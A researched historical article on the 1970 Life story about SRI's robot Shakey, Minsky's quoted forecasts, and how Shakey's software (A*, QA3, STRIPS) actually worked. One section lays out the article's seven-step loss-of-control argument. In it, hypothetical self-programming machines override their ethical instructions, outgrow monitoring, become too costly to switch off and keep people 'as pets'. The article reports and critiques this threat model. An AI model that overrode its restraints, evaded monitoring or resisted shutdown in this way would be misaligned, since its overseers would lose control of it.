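# The 1970 Life article on the robot Shakey and Marvin Minsky's remark about humans as pets

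## Artificial intelligence and its press coverage before November 1970

On 20 November 1970, the American weekly magazine Life published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. The article is best known today for two remarks that Darrach attributed to Marvin Minsky, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first was a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The second was about what might happen once computers had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Cyberneticzoo, a website about early robots, has the full text of the article on its page *1967 – "Shakey"*.

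Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still often cite the forecast as an example of researchers promising too much, because the machine it predicted did not exist by 1978. People who fear losing control of AI quote the pets remark as an early warning from one of the field's founders. It is uncertain whether Minsky said what Darrach printed.

### The people

AI as a named field dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, in which Minsky, a mathematician by training, took part. He joined MIT in 1958, co-founded its AI laboratory and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1969. Darrach placed him at Project MAC, an MIT computing project that the US Defense Department paid for, and gave his age as 42. Minsky had turned 43 on 9 August 1970, so either Darrach spoke to him before then or the magazine got his age wrong. His closest colleague in the article is Seymour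 Papert, also of MIT. In 1969 the two had published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of a type of learning machine that magazines had covered with excitement a few years earlier.

Charles Rosen was the central figure at SRI. Peter Hart, who worked on the robot, calls him the driving force behind the project in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a set of recollections from a 2015 celebration of the robot. Nils Nilsson helped design its planner, the program that worked out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Bertram Raphael had finished his doctoral thesis under Minsky at MIT in 1964 and joined SRI full time in April 1965, so the SRI and MIT groups already had a personal connection. Darrach named Rosen, Nilsson and Raphael as the heads of the project over the previous two years.

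Edward Feigenbaum, who had worked in AI since 1956, remembers that "almost everyone in the field knew almost everyone" and that they all read one another's papers. The journalist Darrach visited both SRI and MIT, two of the few laboratories that mattered. Researchers had few ideas to build on and very little computing power. Feigenbaum did his thesis work in the late 1950s on a machine that performed at most 2,500 operations a second. By 1966 the largest computer that SRI could have bought from the Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading maker, did 250,000 additions a second and had about 150 kilobytes of memory.

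Darrach was a film critic and a writer of celebrity profiles who had joined Time Inc., the publisher of Life, in 1945. His subjects over the years included Elizabeth Taylor and Marlon Brando, and he wrote Time's 1956 cover story on Marilyn Monroe. This background may help to explain why he wrote about Shakey as a character.

### What SRI wanted the robot for

SRI's formal purpose for the Shakey project was military scouting. Hart dates the proposal that launched the project to January 1965 and recalls that it offered automata for "reconnaissance applications". Cyberneticzoo prints long extracts from a version dated 22 December 1965, titled "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", and notes that earlier drafts carry the January date. The December version answered a request from the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center (RADC) dated only eight days earlier, so SRI had evidently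 started writing before the request arrived.

In that document, SRI's long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 was a machine that could gather, process and transmit information "in a hostile environment". Such a machine might perceive its surroundings in detail, pick out the important patterns and use them to build an internal model of the world. It might also run experiments to test that model, remember what it had done, adjust its actions to pursue a mission as conditions changed, and learn from a teacher or from chance experience. To work towards this, SRI proposed a large computer controlling a simple vehicle with visual, tactile and acoustic sensors. The team would test its theories on a real machine early to expose practical problems.

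Rosen's own motive was scientific. According to Hart, he wanted a test bed that would combine all the parts of AI in one system for the first time: reasoning, planning, machine learning, computer vision, understanding ordinary language, and even speech. Researchers had mostly worked on these separately. Some wrote programs that proved theorems or played checkers, while others tried to get machines to find lines and shapes in pictures.

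Some of the reconnaissance language was perhaps a cover story for the sponsor, but the two aims called for much the same research. A machine that could scout hostile ground without a human driver would need nearly everything on Rosen's list, and in 1965 nobody had a working version of it.

ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), funded the Shakey project and much of the rest of the field. Darrach had good grounds for telling his readers that the Pentagon was paying for most AI research. The project ran from 1966 to 1972. Hart writes that it ended because the funding climate had changed, not because the team had run out of ideas. Feigenbaum describes the agency's support shifting from robots towards speech understanding and programs built on expert knowledge.

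The team seems to have worried about how its work would sound. At first they called the machine an "automaton", and Hart suspects that they avoided "robot" because it sounded like science fiction. They let in almost anyone who wanted to look, and Hart's stories about the visitors give some idea of what outsiders thought of the machine. A schoolteacher assumed the robot was a hobby and asked the researchers what their real jobs were. A general asked whether they could mount a 36-inch blade on it. Arthur C. Clarke visited just after the 1968 release of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which featured a murderous computer. Minsky had been an adviser on the film, but Clarke mostly wanted to talk about its review in the New York Times.

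### Life and its readers

Henry Luce's company launched Life in 1936, and within a year it was selling more than 1.5 million copies a week. It was primarily a picture magazine, and an average issue in the 1950s had 150 photographs and at least as many advertising images, according to James Madison University's *Life's Circulation*.

By 1970 Life was far bigger, with a circulation of 8.5 million according to *Another Look* (1970), a magazine report from that May on its rival Look. The number of readers was larger still, though how much larger is uncertain. *Time Inc.'s Trials* (MacDougall, 1969), a Wall Street Journal report, described an advertisement in which Life claimed to reach 48 million adults and children a week, or one American in four. The same report gave Life's 1969 circulation as 8.6 million, which implies between five and six readers per copy. Life used the readership figure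 to sell advertising space and had every reason to make it large. Even the circulation alone was an enormous audience for an article about a laboratory robot, and most of those readers must have had no other source on the subject.

Life was also losing advertisers to television. An average issue carried 91 pages of advertisements in 1956 and only 54 in 1968, as MacDougall reported, and a full colour page cost $64,200, about the price of a minute of television time during a professional football game. Some of its subscribers came from the failing Saturday Evening Post. Time Inc. announced in December 1972 that it would close the magazine. By then Life had lost an estimated $30 million in four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Life Magazine Bites the Dust* (1972).

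Life's editors had responded partly by changing what they printed. MacDougall noted longer stories that often reflected the writer's own opinion, and more muckraking. "We're a crusading magazine," George Hunt, then the managing editor, told him. Darrach's article, which was long, personal and alarmed, fits that description well. This does not show that anyone at Life asked Darrach to exaggerate, but he came back from the laboratories frightened, and the magazine was willing to print stories that expressed such reactions.

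### Thinking machines in the magazines

Life had published a similar warning in the spring of 1961, in a long feature by Warren R. Young headlined "The Machines Are Taking Over". Its subtitle warned that computers might soon outthink man. The Rough Type blog post *The machines are taking over* quotes the feature at some length. Young wrote that the American economy was nearing "the point of no return" in its reliance on computers. He expected them to make middle management obsolete and said they were already taking over professional work in fields including engineering, finance and business. He also wrote that they were composing passable pop songs and "Beatnik poems" and would soon translate Russian.

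Young seems to have been most unsettled by the Perceptron, a machine that the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built to learn to recognise pictures. Young wrote that it was so complex that its inventor could no longer predict how it would react to a new problem, but he also quoted an expert who thought that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". He finished with a joke that he said computer designers were telling, in which a weary programmer asks his machine whether there is a God and it answers that there is now.

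Nine years before Darrach's article, Life's readers had read about a learning machine whose maker could not predict it, an expert's conditional reassurance, and a computer in the place of God. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in Fortune, another Time Inc. magazine, took up the same fears but aimed to calm them. Gilbert Burck sorted them into three. Computers might put intolerable numbers of people out of work. They might become so intelligent that they would push most people into a humiliating and inferior role. Or people might hand over their important decisions, including moral ones, because a machine's answers looked so neat. Burck dismissed the fear of unemployment and devoted the article to the other two.

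His main source for the case against machine supremacy was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned from experience and now regularly beat him. Samuel did not think this made the program his superior. He argued that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that its analysis was unimaginative. He accepted that programs would one day rewrite their own rules, and that one machine would program another or even design a more powerful successor. Darrach's 1970 article would describe a similar process as a spiral running out of control. But Samuel argued that no machine could do any of this until a person had shown it how, and that people would stay on top because they would have to understand more in order to teach it.

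The argument's weak point is its assumption that people always understand what they have started. Young's description of the Perceptron, if accurate, was already evidence against that assumption. Samuel himself made an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which he thought might act independently of its makers. He put the odds of anyone building one at about the same as those of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

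Burck supported this with an estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections, at 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection, would cost more than a billion billion dollars. But his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a trillion connections and a total of roughly $10 billion. The cost would reach a billion billion dollars only if every cell connected to every other one. Burck took the total from unnamed others and apparently did not check it, an example of how reassuring articles could be as careless as frightening ones.

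Burck also covered optimists such as Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. With three years left, Simon stood by the prediction. By the 1967 deadline no computer was anywhere near the chess title, so a prominent forecast had already failed when Darrach went looking for more. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, meanwhile, was arguing that AI was impossible in principle. Hart also recalls labour leaders who feared for factory jobs. Rosen called such people "naysayers" and carried on.

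Burck counted Minsky among the most assiduous optimists. He reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways, but only after very smart people had worked very long hours. Minsky told him that a machine able to hold a reasonable conversation might come in ten years, or in five with hard work, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it."

Minsky's 1964 prediction looked thirty years ahead, to 1994. The forecast Darrach printed in 1970 gave dates from 1973 to 1978. It was also harder to meet, since a computer could be smarter than people "in many ways" and still lack the general intelligence of an average person. Either Minsky had become much more confident by 1970, or his words changed between the interview and the printed article.

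## What the article reported about human-level machines and loss of control

Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* opened at SRI with the robot finding a wooden block and pushing it off a platform, a scene that researchers later disputed. Darrach then moved quickly to the claim that "machines can think". He defined thinking as using judgment or as reflecting to reach a conclusion, and wrote that in some of these respects the computer controlling Shakey could think better than a person. But the respects he named were recall and mathematical agility, which are in neither definition. The forecast came in the article's next paragraph.

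From there on, the article mixes quotations from Minsky, paraphrases of him, and a good deal of Darrach's own opinion. Darrach credited one of the most alarming ideas to "the men at Project MAC" without saying how many he meant. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) lists Minsky and Papert first under the heading of the project's Artificial Intelligence Group, and they are the only two people from Project MAC whom Darrach named, so the phrase may mean little more than the two of them. It matters which statements are Minsky's because he later denied making the forecast, and his denial has no bearing on what Darrach wrote as himself.

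### The forecast and its five tests

Darrach introduced Minsky as a polymath who had recently spoken to him "with quiet certitude". He quoted Minsky directly as predicting that "in from three to eight years" people would have a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". He also quoted Minsky's explanation that he meant a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

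The five tests require a wide range of abilities. Reading Shakespeare takes a command of language and some understanding of why people behave as they do, and office politics takes a great deal of that understanding. Greasing a car is manual work that needs something like eyes and hands. "Have a fight" could mean a quarrel or a physical fight. A machine built for any one of these tasks would be useless at most of the others, which is presumably why the list is so varied. The quotation doesn't define what counts as passing any of the tests. A computer in 1970 could print a joke that somebody had typed into it, and hardly anyone would have called that telling a joke, but other cases would be less obvious.

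The forecast went beyond a machine as intelligent as an average person. Once it existed, Minsky said in Darrach's account, it would "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed". It would be "at genius level" within a few months, and after a few more "its powers will be incalculable". Taken literally, this means a machine could go from ordinary ability to something beyond measurement in about a year, as early as 1974. The quotation includes no reason for this speed. It also describes a machine that learns quickly, while later in the article Darrach described a somewhat different process, in which machines design and build other machines.

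Luke Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many old predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, so that he could read them in context. Even so, Muehlhauser (2016) changes the wording of this part, saying the machine would be "able to educate itself" where Life printed that it would "begin to". Life's version is bolder because it predicts that the machine would actually start. Life also ran the heading "Computers will be playing office politics" above the page with the forecast, which turned one of Minsky's five examples into an unqualified prediction with no speaker or date.

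Little else in the article supports so short a timetable. Darrach reported that the largest standard computer on the market could store about 36 million bits in a six-foot cube, and that a planned machine would store more than a trillion in the same space, an increase of nearly 28,000 times. One estimate put the capacity of the human brain at a trillion bits, which does make a machine with a brain-sized memory sound close. But Darrach also wrote that hardware mattered less than sophisticated programming, and his report on programming was mixed. He thought that an MIT chess program would "probably master the masters" in four or five years, but he admitted that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language. He wrote that no program could handle a large vocabulary, or read a book and learn from it as a person does.

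In the autumn of 1970, Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on the problem of learning, by trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain to the machine that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch". If the project finished on schedule in the autumn of 1972, the early end of the forecast left about a year to progress from nursery rhymes to a machine that could read Shakespeare by late 1973, which would have been astonishing. The later end left six years, which is still very fast. Darrach included both timetables in the article but did not remark on the difference.

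### "Give us 15 years"

Darrach wrote that he smiled at his own "instant credulity", as people do when they realise that clever science fiction has taken them in, and then checked Minsky's forecast with other people working on AI. Many of them told him that the timetable might be "somewhat wishful". A common remark was "give us 15 years", which would have put the machine in 1985. By his account, all of them agreed that such a machine would come and that it could start a third industrial revolution, wipe out war and poverty, and compress centuries of progress in science, education and the arts.

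If this is accurate, the forecast was an outlier even among enthusiasts, because the common reply was nearly double its longest estimate. But Darrach did not name any of these researchers or give a number for "many" or "all", so readers could not tell how many people he had asked.

The nearest thing to an independent check is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in Nature, reported the results. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years or less, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, warns in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that Michie gave little detail about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll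 himself.

Someone who told Darrach in 1970 that human-level machines were 15 years away would have been among the optimistic 27 percent in 1972. Either Darrach talked mostly to the optimists, or opinion changed a good deal in those two years. The first seems more likely, because he visited laboratories that were trying to build intelligent machines, and people who expect no success for fifty years don't often choose that work.

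The word "all" is also hard to reconcile with a later passage in the article, where Darrach wrote that some computer experts seriously doubted whether circuitry would ever capture the finer processes of the human mind. Perhaps he did not count them among the people "working on Artificial Intelligence" whom he had consulted.

His account of the fears was better supported. Straight after the list of benefits, he wrote that "a number of computer scientists" worried that the godsend might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control. He quoted only one of them, again Minsky: "Man's limited mind" might not be able "to control such immense mentalities". But "a number" was fair, and if anything cautious. In the 1972 poll, as AI Impacts summarises it, roughly as many respondents thought a takeover by AI was a substantial risk as thought the risk negligible. Far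 fewer called it overwhelming.

### From self-writing programs to independent machines

A robot that pushes blocks is very different from a machine that nobody can control. To connect the two, Darrach gave several reasons to think that computers would come to act independently, but these reasons varied widely in quality.

He began with programs that imitated personality. John Loehlin, a psychologist at the University of Texas, had written one called Aldous with three emotions. Love made it signal approach, fear made it signal withdrawal and anger made it signal attack. Loehlin could change its character by altering how strong or likely each response was, and he could put two or more copies in one computer and let them make friends or fight. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford, had given a program conflicting beliefs about its father and let it converse with a second program that played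 the psychiatrist. The patient program might forget its conflicts, lie about them or discuss them truthfully. There were so many possible sequences that Colby could never be exactly sure which it would produce.

Life had made the same point about the Perceptron in 1961. The point is weaker than it sounds, because something can be unpredictable, as a throw of the dice is, without being independent in any sense that should worry people.

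The work of Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford was better evidence. They were using a computer on a series of chemistry problems, and writing a new program for each one slowed them down. Lederberg wondered whether they could teach the computer how they wrote the programs and then "let it program itself". Darrach reported that, after some initial success in chemistry, Lederberg was convinced that computers could do this in any field, and that in the reasonably near future they would write programs that write programs, and so on without an obvious end. The chemistry work did show a machine taking over part of its programmers' job. The extension to every other subject was Lederberg's opinion, and the article contains no second example.

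Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, went much further and told Darrach that every system that does one thing after another has free will. He reasoned that such a system, whether a person or a computer, always has more options than it can use and so must choose among them. That definition would give a payroll program free will, which suggests that it is wrong. His premise that people do one thing after another was also doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had pointed out in a 1961 discussion quoted by Muehlhauser that computers generally did one small operation at a time, while the nervous system seemed to have a large share of its cells active at once.

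Darrach reported that many computer scientists disagreed and thought that people who talked about computer autonomy were indulging in "a lot of cybernetic hoopla". But he named none of them and gave none of their reasons. He dismissed their opinion without answering it, writing that most of them were engineers "preoccupied with the mechanical operations of these machines". Knowing exactly what the machines did could just as easily have made them good judges of the question.

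Their missing argument, which Darrach could have included in one sentence, might have resembled one that Shannon published in 1963. Shannon asked what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over. Judging by the intelligence of existing machines and how hard it was to program problems of any generality, he thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. Muehlhauser reprints the passage as an example of expectations that look reasonable in hindsight.

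Darrach returned to the benefits before discussing the dangers. He quoted Minsky as saying, "The machine dehumanized man, but it could rehumanize him." Darrach himself explained that computers could take over routine work and tedious low-grade thinking, freeing billions of people to spend most of their time as they pleased. Herbert Simon, whose own ten-year predictions had already failed, was less sure that people would enjoy this. He told Darrach that the Puritan work ethic might "crumble too fast" and that masses of people might "succumb to the diseases of leisure". Simon's worry applies even if machines do exactly what people want.

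### The argument about control

Darrach thought dependence on computers a greater danger than idleness, and from it he built up an argument about losing control. He did not number its steps, but there are seven of them, and he gave them in this order:

1. **People come to depend on computers.** Darrach wrote in his own voice that disconnecting the computers would instantly disrupt many American industries, the telephone and power grids, airlines, mail, food distribution and the government bureaucracies. Unnamed experts told him that economic planners would gradually hand over nearly complete control of the economy. The Defense Department might have to let machines plan strategy and tactics, and diplomats would defer to computer models of the Soviet state. He argued for this step, with current examples and with motives for going further: efficiency, lower costs and faster reactions.

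2. **Nothing guarantees that the machines will serve human interests.** This is a paraphrase of Minsky. There is no guarantee unless people provide one, and providing it will be hard, because people have never managed to guarantee that their own decisions are in their own interests. The comparison is short, but it is an argument.

3. **A machine that programs itself could cancel its ethical instructions.** Darrach credited this to nobody. People could program a supercomputer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous machine "could also presumably write a program" that overrode the test. He added that this would require no malice, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints". The word "presumably" is doing most of the work, and the step is an assertion.

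4. **Machines design better machines.** The men at Project MAC reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would lead fairly soon to one able to design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". Minsky's quoted words are "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." There is a sequence here but little argument. Darrach gave no reason why a machine that writes programs should be able to build hardware, or why every round should succeed.

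5. **Monitoring fails.** Darrach wrote, again as himself, that people could make an occasional check on what the machines were doing. But the larger computers were already difficult to monitor and future ones might be far too complex. He gave no example, so this is also an assertion.

6. **Switching the machines off costs too much.** Minsky, in quotation marks, compared turning off a system that defends a country or runs its economy to "cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have the Americans "at their mercy" if the American system were off. He argued for this step with two separate reasons.

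7. **Control may never come back.** "We might never get it back," Minsky said in Darrach's account. He gave no further argument, though the claim follows reasonably well if people depend on the machines, cannot follow what they are doing and dare not switch them off.

The third step has the largest gap, because it covers how a machine could drop its ethical instructions but not why it would. A little later Darrach supplied something like a motive when he imagined a computer that "rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation". On this account, the danger is a machine that does its assigned job too single-mindedly. He did not explain how the computer would come to rank efficiency first when its makers had tried to prevent it. The whole argument depends on this question, and later writers on AI risk spent a great deal of effort on it.

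The sixth step is stronger because it depends on few assumptions. Turning off the computers that ran a country's economy would be ruinous even if they were very stupid, so the point holds even for a reader who rejects the claims about autonomy and spirals. The claim about the Russians is weaker. Neither Minsky nor Darrach gave a source for the three-year gap. Darrach had also just written that disconnecting computers would disrupt Western Europe and the Soviet Union almost as badly as America, so the Soviet side might one day face the same choice. Still, having a rival makes it harder for either country to switch off first, whether or not the gap is exactly three years.

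Minsky had published the core of the fourth step himself. In a 1966 passage that Scientific American has reprinted, he wrote that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and he left open whether people could keep control. He also wrote that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, a limit that Darrach did not mention. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1959, in a report that Muehlhauser quotes. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

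All the direct quotations in these seven steps are Minsky's. Ossorio, Lederberg and Simon appear earlier in the article, on free will, chemistry programs and leisure, but Darrach quoted none of them on people losing control. The rest of the argument comes from "the scientists", the men at Project MAC, and Darrach himself. Life made these sources harder to tell apart by printing "There need be no question of computer malice" as a quotation in a heading over one of the pages. The sentence has no quotation marks or speaker in the text, so anyone leafing through the magazine would have taken Darrach's own comment for a scientist's.

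### The pets remark

Immediately before the passage that made the article famous, Darrach wrote that Minsky and Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of computer control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. This is a paraphrase, and it is the only place in the argument where Darrach names Papert. It makes the next passage a warning against handing over control before solving that problem.

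Darrach then wrote that a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences "could destroy man's social order—or destroy man" if it put efficiency above its ethical obligation. Immediately afterwards, the article quotes Minsky as saying that people might never get control back. He continued, "We would survive at their sufferance," and then, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

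In Minsky's remark, being kept as pets is the lucky outcome once computers have taken control and people live only because the computers allow it. He did not describe the unlucky outcome, but Darrach had just done so in the sentence about destroying man. Even with luck, Minsky said only that the computers "might" decide to keep people as pets. The remark describes what could follow one particular failure, so repeating it as a prediction that people will become pets leaves out both the failure and the luck.

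The pets remark also has no date. Darrach printed the forecast of a human-level machine near the beginning of the article and the pets remark on the last page, and he never said how soon after such a machine arrived people might lose control. Neither he nor Minsky, as quoted, predicted a machine takeover in the 1970s, though a reader who puts the two quotations together would infer one, and Darrach may well have wanted to leave that impression.

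Readers cannot tell from the article whether Minsky meant the pets remark as a joke. Darrach described Minsky's manner when he gave the forecast and noted that he was smiling during a later exchange, but wrote nothing about how he delivered this line. Life used the remark as the heading of the final page without the two sentences before it, so readers saw it before they learned that the keepers would be machines.

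### The Pentagon and Ross Quillian

The people at Project MAC told Darrach that even without a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than man would severely damage man's sense of his own worth. Darrach asked Minsky whether the human brain was out of date and whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living matter. "And why not?" Minsky replied. The brain, he said, was "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". He smiled during this exchange. Darrach concluded that Minsky had lived too long among ideas and circuits, but he also called men like him admirable and even heroic, and thought they were "haunted by what they have done". He reserved his contempt for lesser researchers who never stopped to wonder what their work might do to the world.

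Darrach was even harder on the Pentagon, which was paying for most of the research. He quoted Minsky as saying "I have warned them again and again" that the work was heading into "very dangerous country", and adding, "They don't seem to understand." If Minsky said this, he was talking about his own sponsor. In December 1970, the month after the article came out, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, acknowledged the Defense Department's support for their laboratory and set out the work they wanted to do next. Someone can consistently warn a sponsor and still want its money, particularly if they think careful people should do the work. But the claim is difficult to check, because Darrach did not report whom Minsky had warned, when, or about what danger. Nor did he report asking anyone at the Pentagon for a reply.

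Darrach was confused and worried by what he had heard at Project MAC, so he went to see Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, hoping Quillian would cheer him up. He described Quillian as a nice, warm man with a house full of dogs and children, and as one of the best-balanced people in the field. Quillian told him he hoped people and "these ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they could not, people might have to choose sides, and he already knew which he would choose. "My loyalties go to intelligent life," he said, "no matter in what medium it may arise."

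Strictly speaking, Quillian did not choose between people and machines here, since both would be intelligent life. But he had just said that he knew his choice, and he would hardly have needed to mention the medium if he meant to side with the humans. This danger differs from the ones Minsky described because a person gives up the human side willingly, and the machine does not have to take anything. Darrach printed the sentence without comment and ended the article there.

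## What Shakey could do, compared with the article's description

Darrach opened his article with a demonstration. A young SRI scientist introduced the robot as "the first electronic person", apparently without joking, and typed an order to push a block off a platform. The order went to a computer in a nearby room. The robot slowly turned its head full circle, then rolled out of the room and down a corridor at about four miles an hour while the two men hurried to keep up. It stopped at every open door, turned its head towards the room and moved on. The fourth room contained a platform one foot high and eight feet long, with a large wooden block on it.

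The robot stopped and faced the platform for about five seconds. Darrach thought its wheels were too small to climb it, and he got gooseflesh when he decided that the robot was thinking the same. Its head turned until the camera pointed at a wide ramp on the other side of the room. The robot drove round the ramp, pushed it to the platform and backed off a few feet. Only one corner of the ramp was touching the platform, so the robot closed the gap. Then it "charged up the slope" and gently pushed the block off.

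The surviving evidence supports the article's account of the ramp task much better than its account of Shakey's speed and door-to-door search. Cyberneticzoo's page *1967* has four photographs of Shakey doing the ramp task, dated 7 October 1969, more than 13 months before the article. The caption gives the same main steps as the article: find a ramp, push it against the platform, roll up it and push the box onto the floor.

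### The vehicle and its surroundings

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a movable head on top, as Hart describes it in the recollections that Kuipers and colleagues published. The head held a television camera and a laser range finder, which measured the distance to walls and objects. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the most useful parts of SRI's technical reports, describes the rest of the hardware in detail. Seven touch sensors, called cat whiskers, detected collisions, and a push bar detected whether the robot was still in contact with its load. Normally the robot stopped if the bar lost contact, and it would not move while a whisker was touching something.

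Darrach correctly wrote that Shakey had six small motors. Two drove the wheels, one on each side, and the other four turned the head, tilted it, focused the camera and adjusted the lens opening. The original design included retractable arms, but the team left them out to keep the mechanics simple, so Shakey could move objects only by pushing them.

The vehicle carried control circuits but not the computer that ran its main programs. At first a cable connected the two, and its length limited how far the robot could travel. Two radio links later replaced the cable, one for commands and sensor readings and one for television pictures. The first computer was an SDS 940, which SRI replaced in 1970 with a more powerful PDP-10. The team had decided in 1966 not to spend time shrinking a computer to fit inside the robot, because they expected the industry to produce small, powerful machines eventually.

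Hart describes the robot's world as half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks. The researchers made everything in it as easy to see as they could:

- The objects were plain boxes and wedges with flat surfaces and no markings. The team painted them red, grey or white. They had originally used black for contrast, but the range finder needed reflected light, and red looked dark to the camera while still reflecting enough of the laser.
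- The walls and floor were light in colour, and the researchers chose floor tiles without any marks that the camera could detect.
- Evenly spaced fluorescent lights removed nearly all shadows.
- A dark baseboard ran along the bottom of the walls, so that the line between wall and floor showed up clearly.

The computer also used the baseboards to correct its estimate of Shakey's position. It ordinarily made this estimate by counting the turns of the robot's wheels, and small errors built up as Shakey moved. To correct them, a program took a picture of a landmark such as the corner of a room, traced the baseboards and compared the corner's actual position with the predicted one. The scientist in Darrach's article says that the robot "guides himself by watching the baseboards", which is roughly correct, though it sounds more like continuous steering than an occasional check.

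Even in these rooms the vision programs made many mistakes. Nilsson (2010), in a history of AI, calls Shakey's vision "really quite primitive". He cites a 1971 SRI report in which the team admitted that the programs often merged two walls that met at a corner and that shadows and reflections could still cause false alarms about obstacles. An earlier SRI report called the team's first step towards general vision "very small indeed".

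Darrach wrote that the researchers could teach Shakey to recognise a familiar human face "merely by adding a few equations". This is one of the worst errors in the article. Shakey's vision program had trouble telling two walls apart and was far from able to recognise faces. His explanation of how the vision programs found edges, by looking for sharp boundaries between light and dark areas, was much better.

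### The software of 1969

The first complete version of the robot ran on the SDS 940. *A Mobile Automation* (Nilsson, 1969) described programs that processed sensor data, stored information about the surroundings, and planned the movements that a task required. The programs stored this information as a grid map and as a list of statements in formal logic. For example, AT(ROBOT, 7, 5) gave the robot's position, and PUSHABLE(BOX1) meant that the robot could push a particular box.

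For finding routes, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael invented a method called A* (pronounced "A star"), which they published in 1968 and which programmers still use in driving directions and computer games. The program first picked out points near the corners of obstacles that the robot could safely pass through. It then gave each point a score:

score = distance travelled so far + straight-line distance still to go

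The program always explored the point with the lowest score next. Suppose one point is 3 feet from the robot and 10 feet from the goal, for a score of 13, and another is 6 feet from the robot and 5 feet from the goal, for a score of 11. The program tries the second point first, even though it is farther from the robot. No real route is shorter than a straight line, so the score never overestimates the length of the best route through a point. The three researchers used this to prove that A* always finds a shortest route. Darrach wrote that Shakey could work out another route when a gap between a wall and a desk was too narrow, which is a fair account of route-finding for a general reader.

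Tasks that needed several different actions also needed a planner. The first was QA3, a program that proved theorems. The researchers supplied statements about the world and about the effects of each action, and QA3 tried to prove that there was some situation in which the goal was true. If it succeeded, the proof contained the list of actions. For the ramp task, the answer would look roughly like this:

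result(push box, result(climb ramp, result(push ramp, start)))

The innermost action comes first. Starting from the initial situation, the robot pushes the ramp, then climbs it, then pushes the box.

With this method, QA3 could not assume that anything stayed the same after an action unless the researchers had stated that it did. Before the robot could push the box off the platform, the planner had to prove that the box was still up there. That took one statement that pushing the ramp doesn't move the box, and another that climbing the ramp doesn't either. The researchers needed similar statements for everything else that each action left unchanged, and the planner had to reason about them all. This difficulty became known as the frame problem. Because of it, as Nilsson recalls, QA3 could make only the simplest plans of two or three steps, and anything much longer used up the computer's memory.

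### The rewrite and STRIPS

After the change of computer, the team rewrote most of the software and left the vehicle nearly as it was. According to SRI's *Final Report* for the year to October 1971, from late 1969 until early 1971 the team mainly assembled the new computer and designed and wrote the new programs. They completed the second version of Shakey in 1971. Life therefore published its 1970 article during the rewrite, about a year after the first version was complete.

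The best-known part of the second version is the planner STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, by Richard Fikes and Nilsson. Nilsson's idea was to reverse QA3's assumption, so that everything stays the same unless an action's description mentions a change. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the robot can do it. It also has a delete list of facts that may no longer be true afterwards and an add list of facts that the action makes true. The planner copies every other fact into the new situation.

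According to Nilsson, Fikes had finished programming STRIPS "by 1970 or so", and they published it in 1971. It could typically produce a plan of about six actions in around two minutes on the PDP-10.

The second version of the software had several levels. The lowest level consisted of simple commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the head. Programs at the next level carried out larger actions, such as pushing an object or going through a doorway. These programs retried after failures. If a box slipped off the push bar, for example, the pushing program moved the robot back into position and tried again. STRIPS arranged these larger actions into plans. PLANEX, the top-level program, carried out the plan, checked whether it was working, and found a way to continue if something went wrong.

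### The ramp task as a plan

L. Stephen Coles, a former student of Herbert Simon, set up the ramp task to test whether Shakey could reason indirectly. He based it on a puzzle made famous by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. In Coles's version, the robot had to act on the ramp before it could act on the box.

Coles and his colleagues described the successful run in an SRI report of November 1969. SRI's *Research on Intelligent Automata* (1970), probably the government edition of the same report, gives 3 November 1969 as the end of the contract. The team took the photographs less than four weeks before that date, so they may have wanted to finish with a good demonstration.

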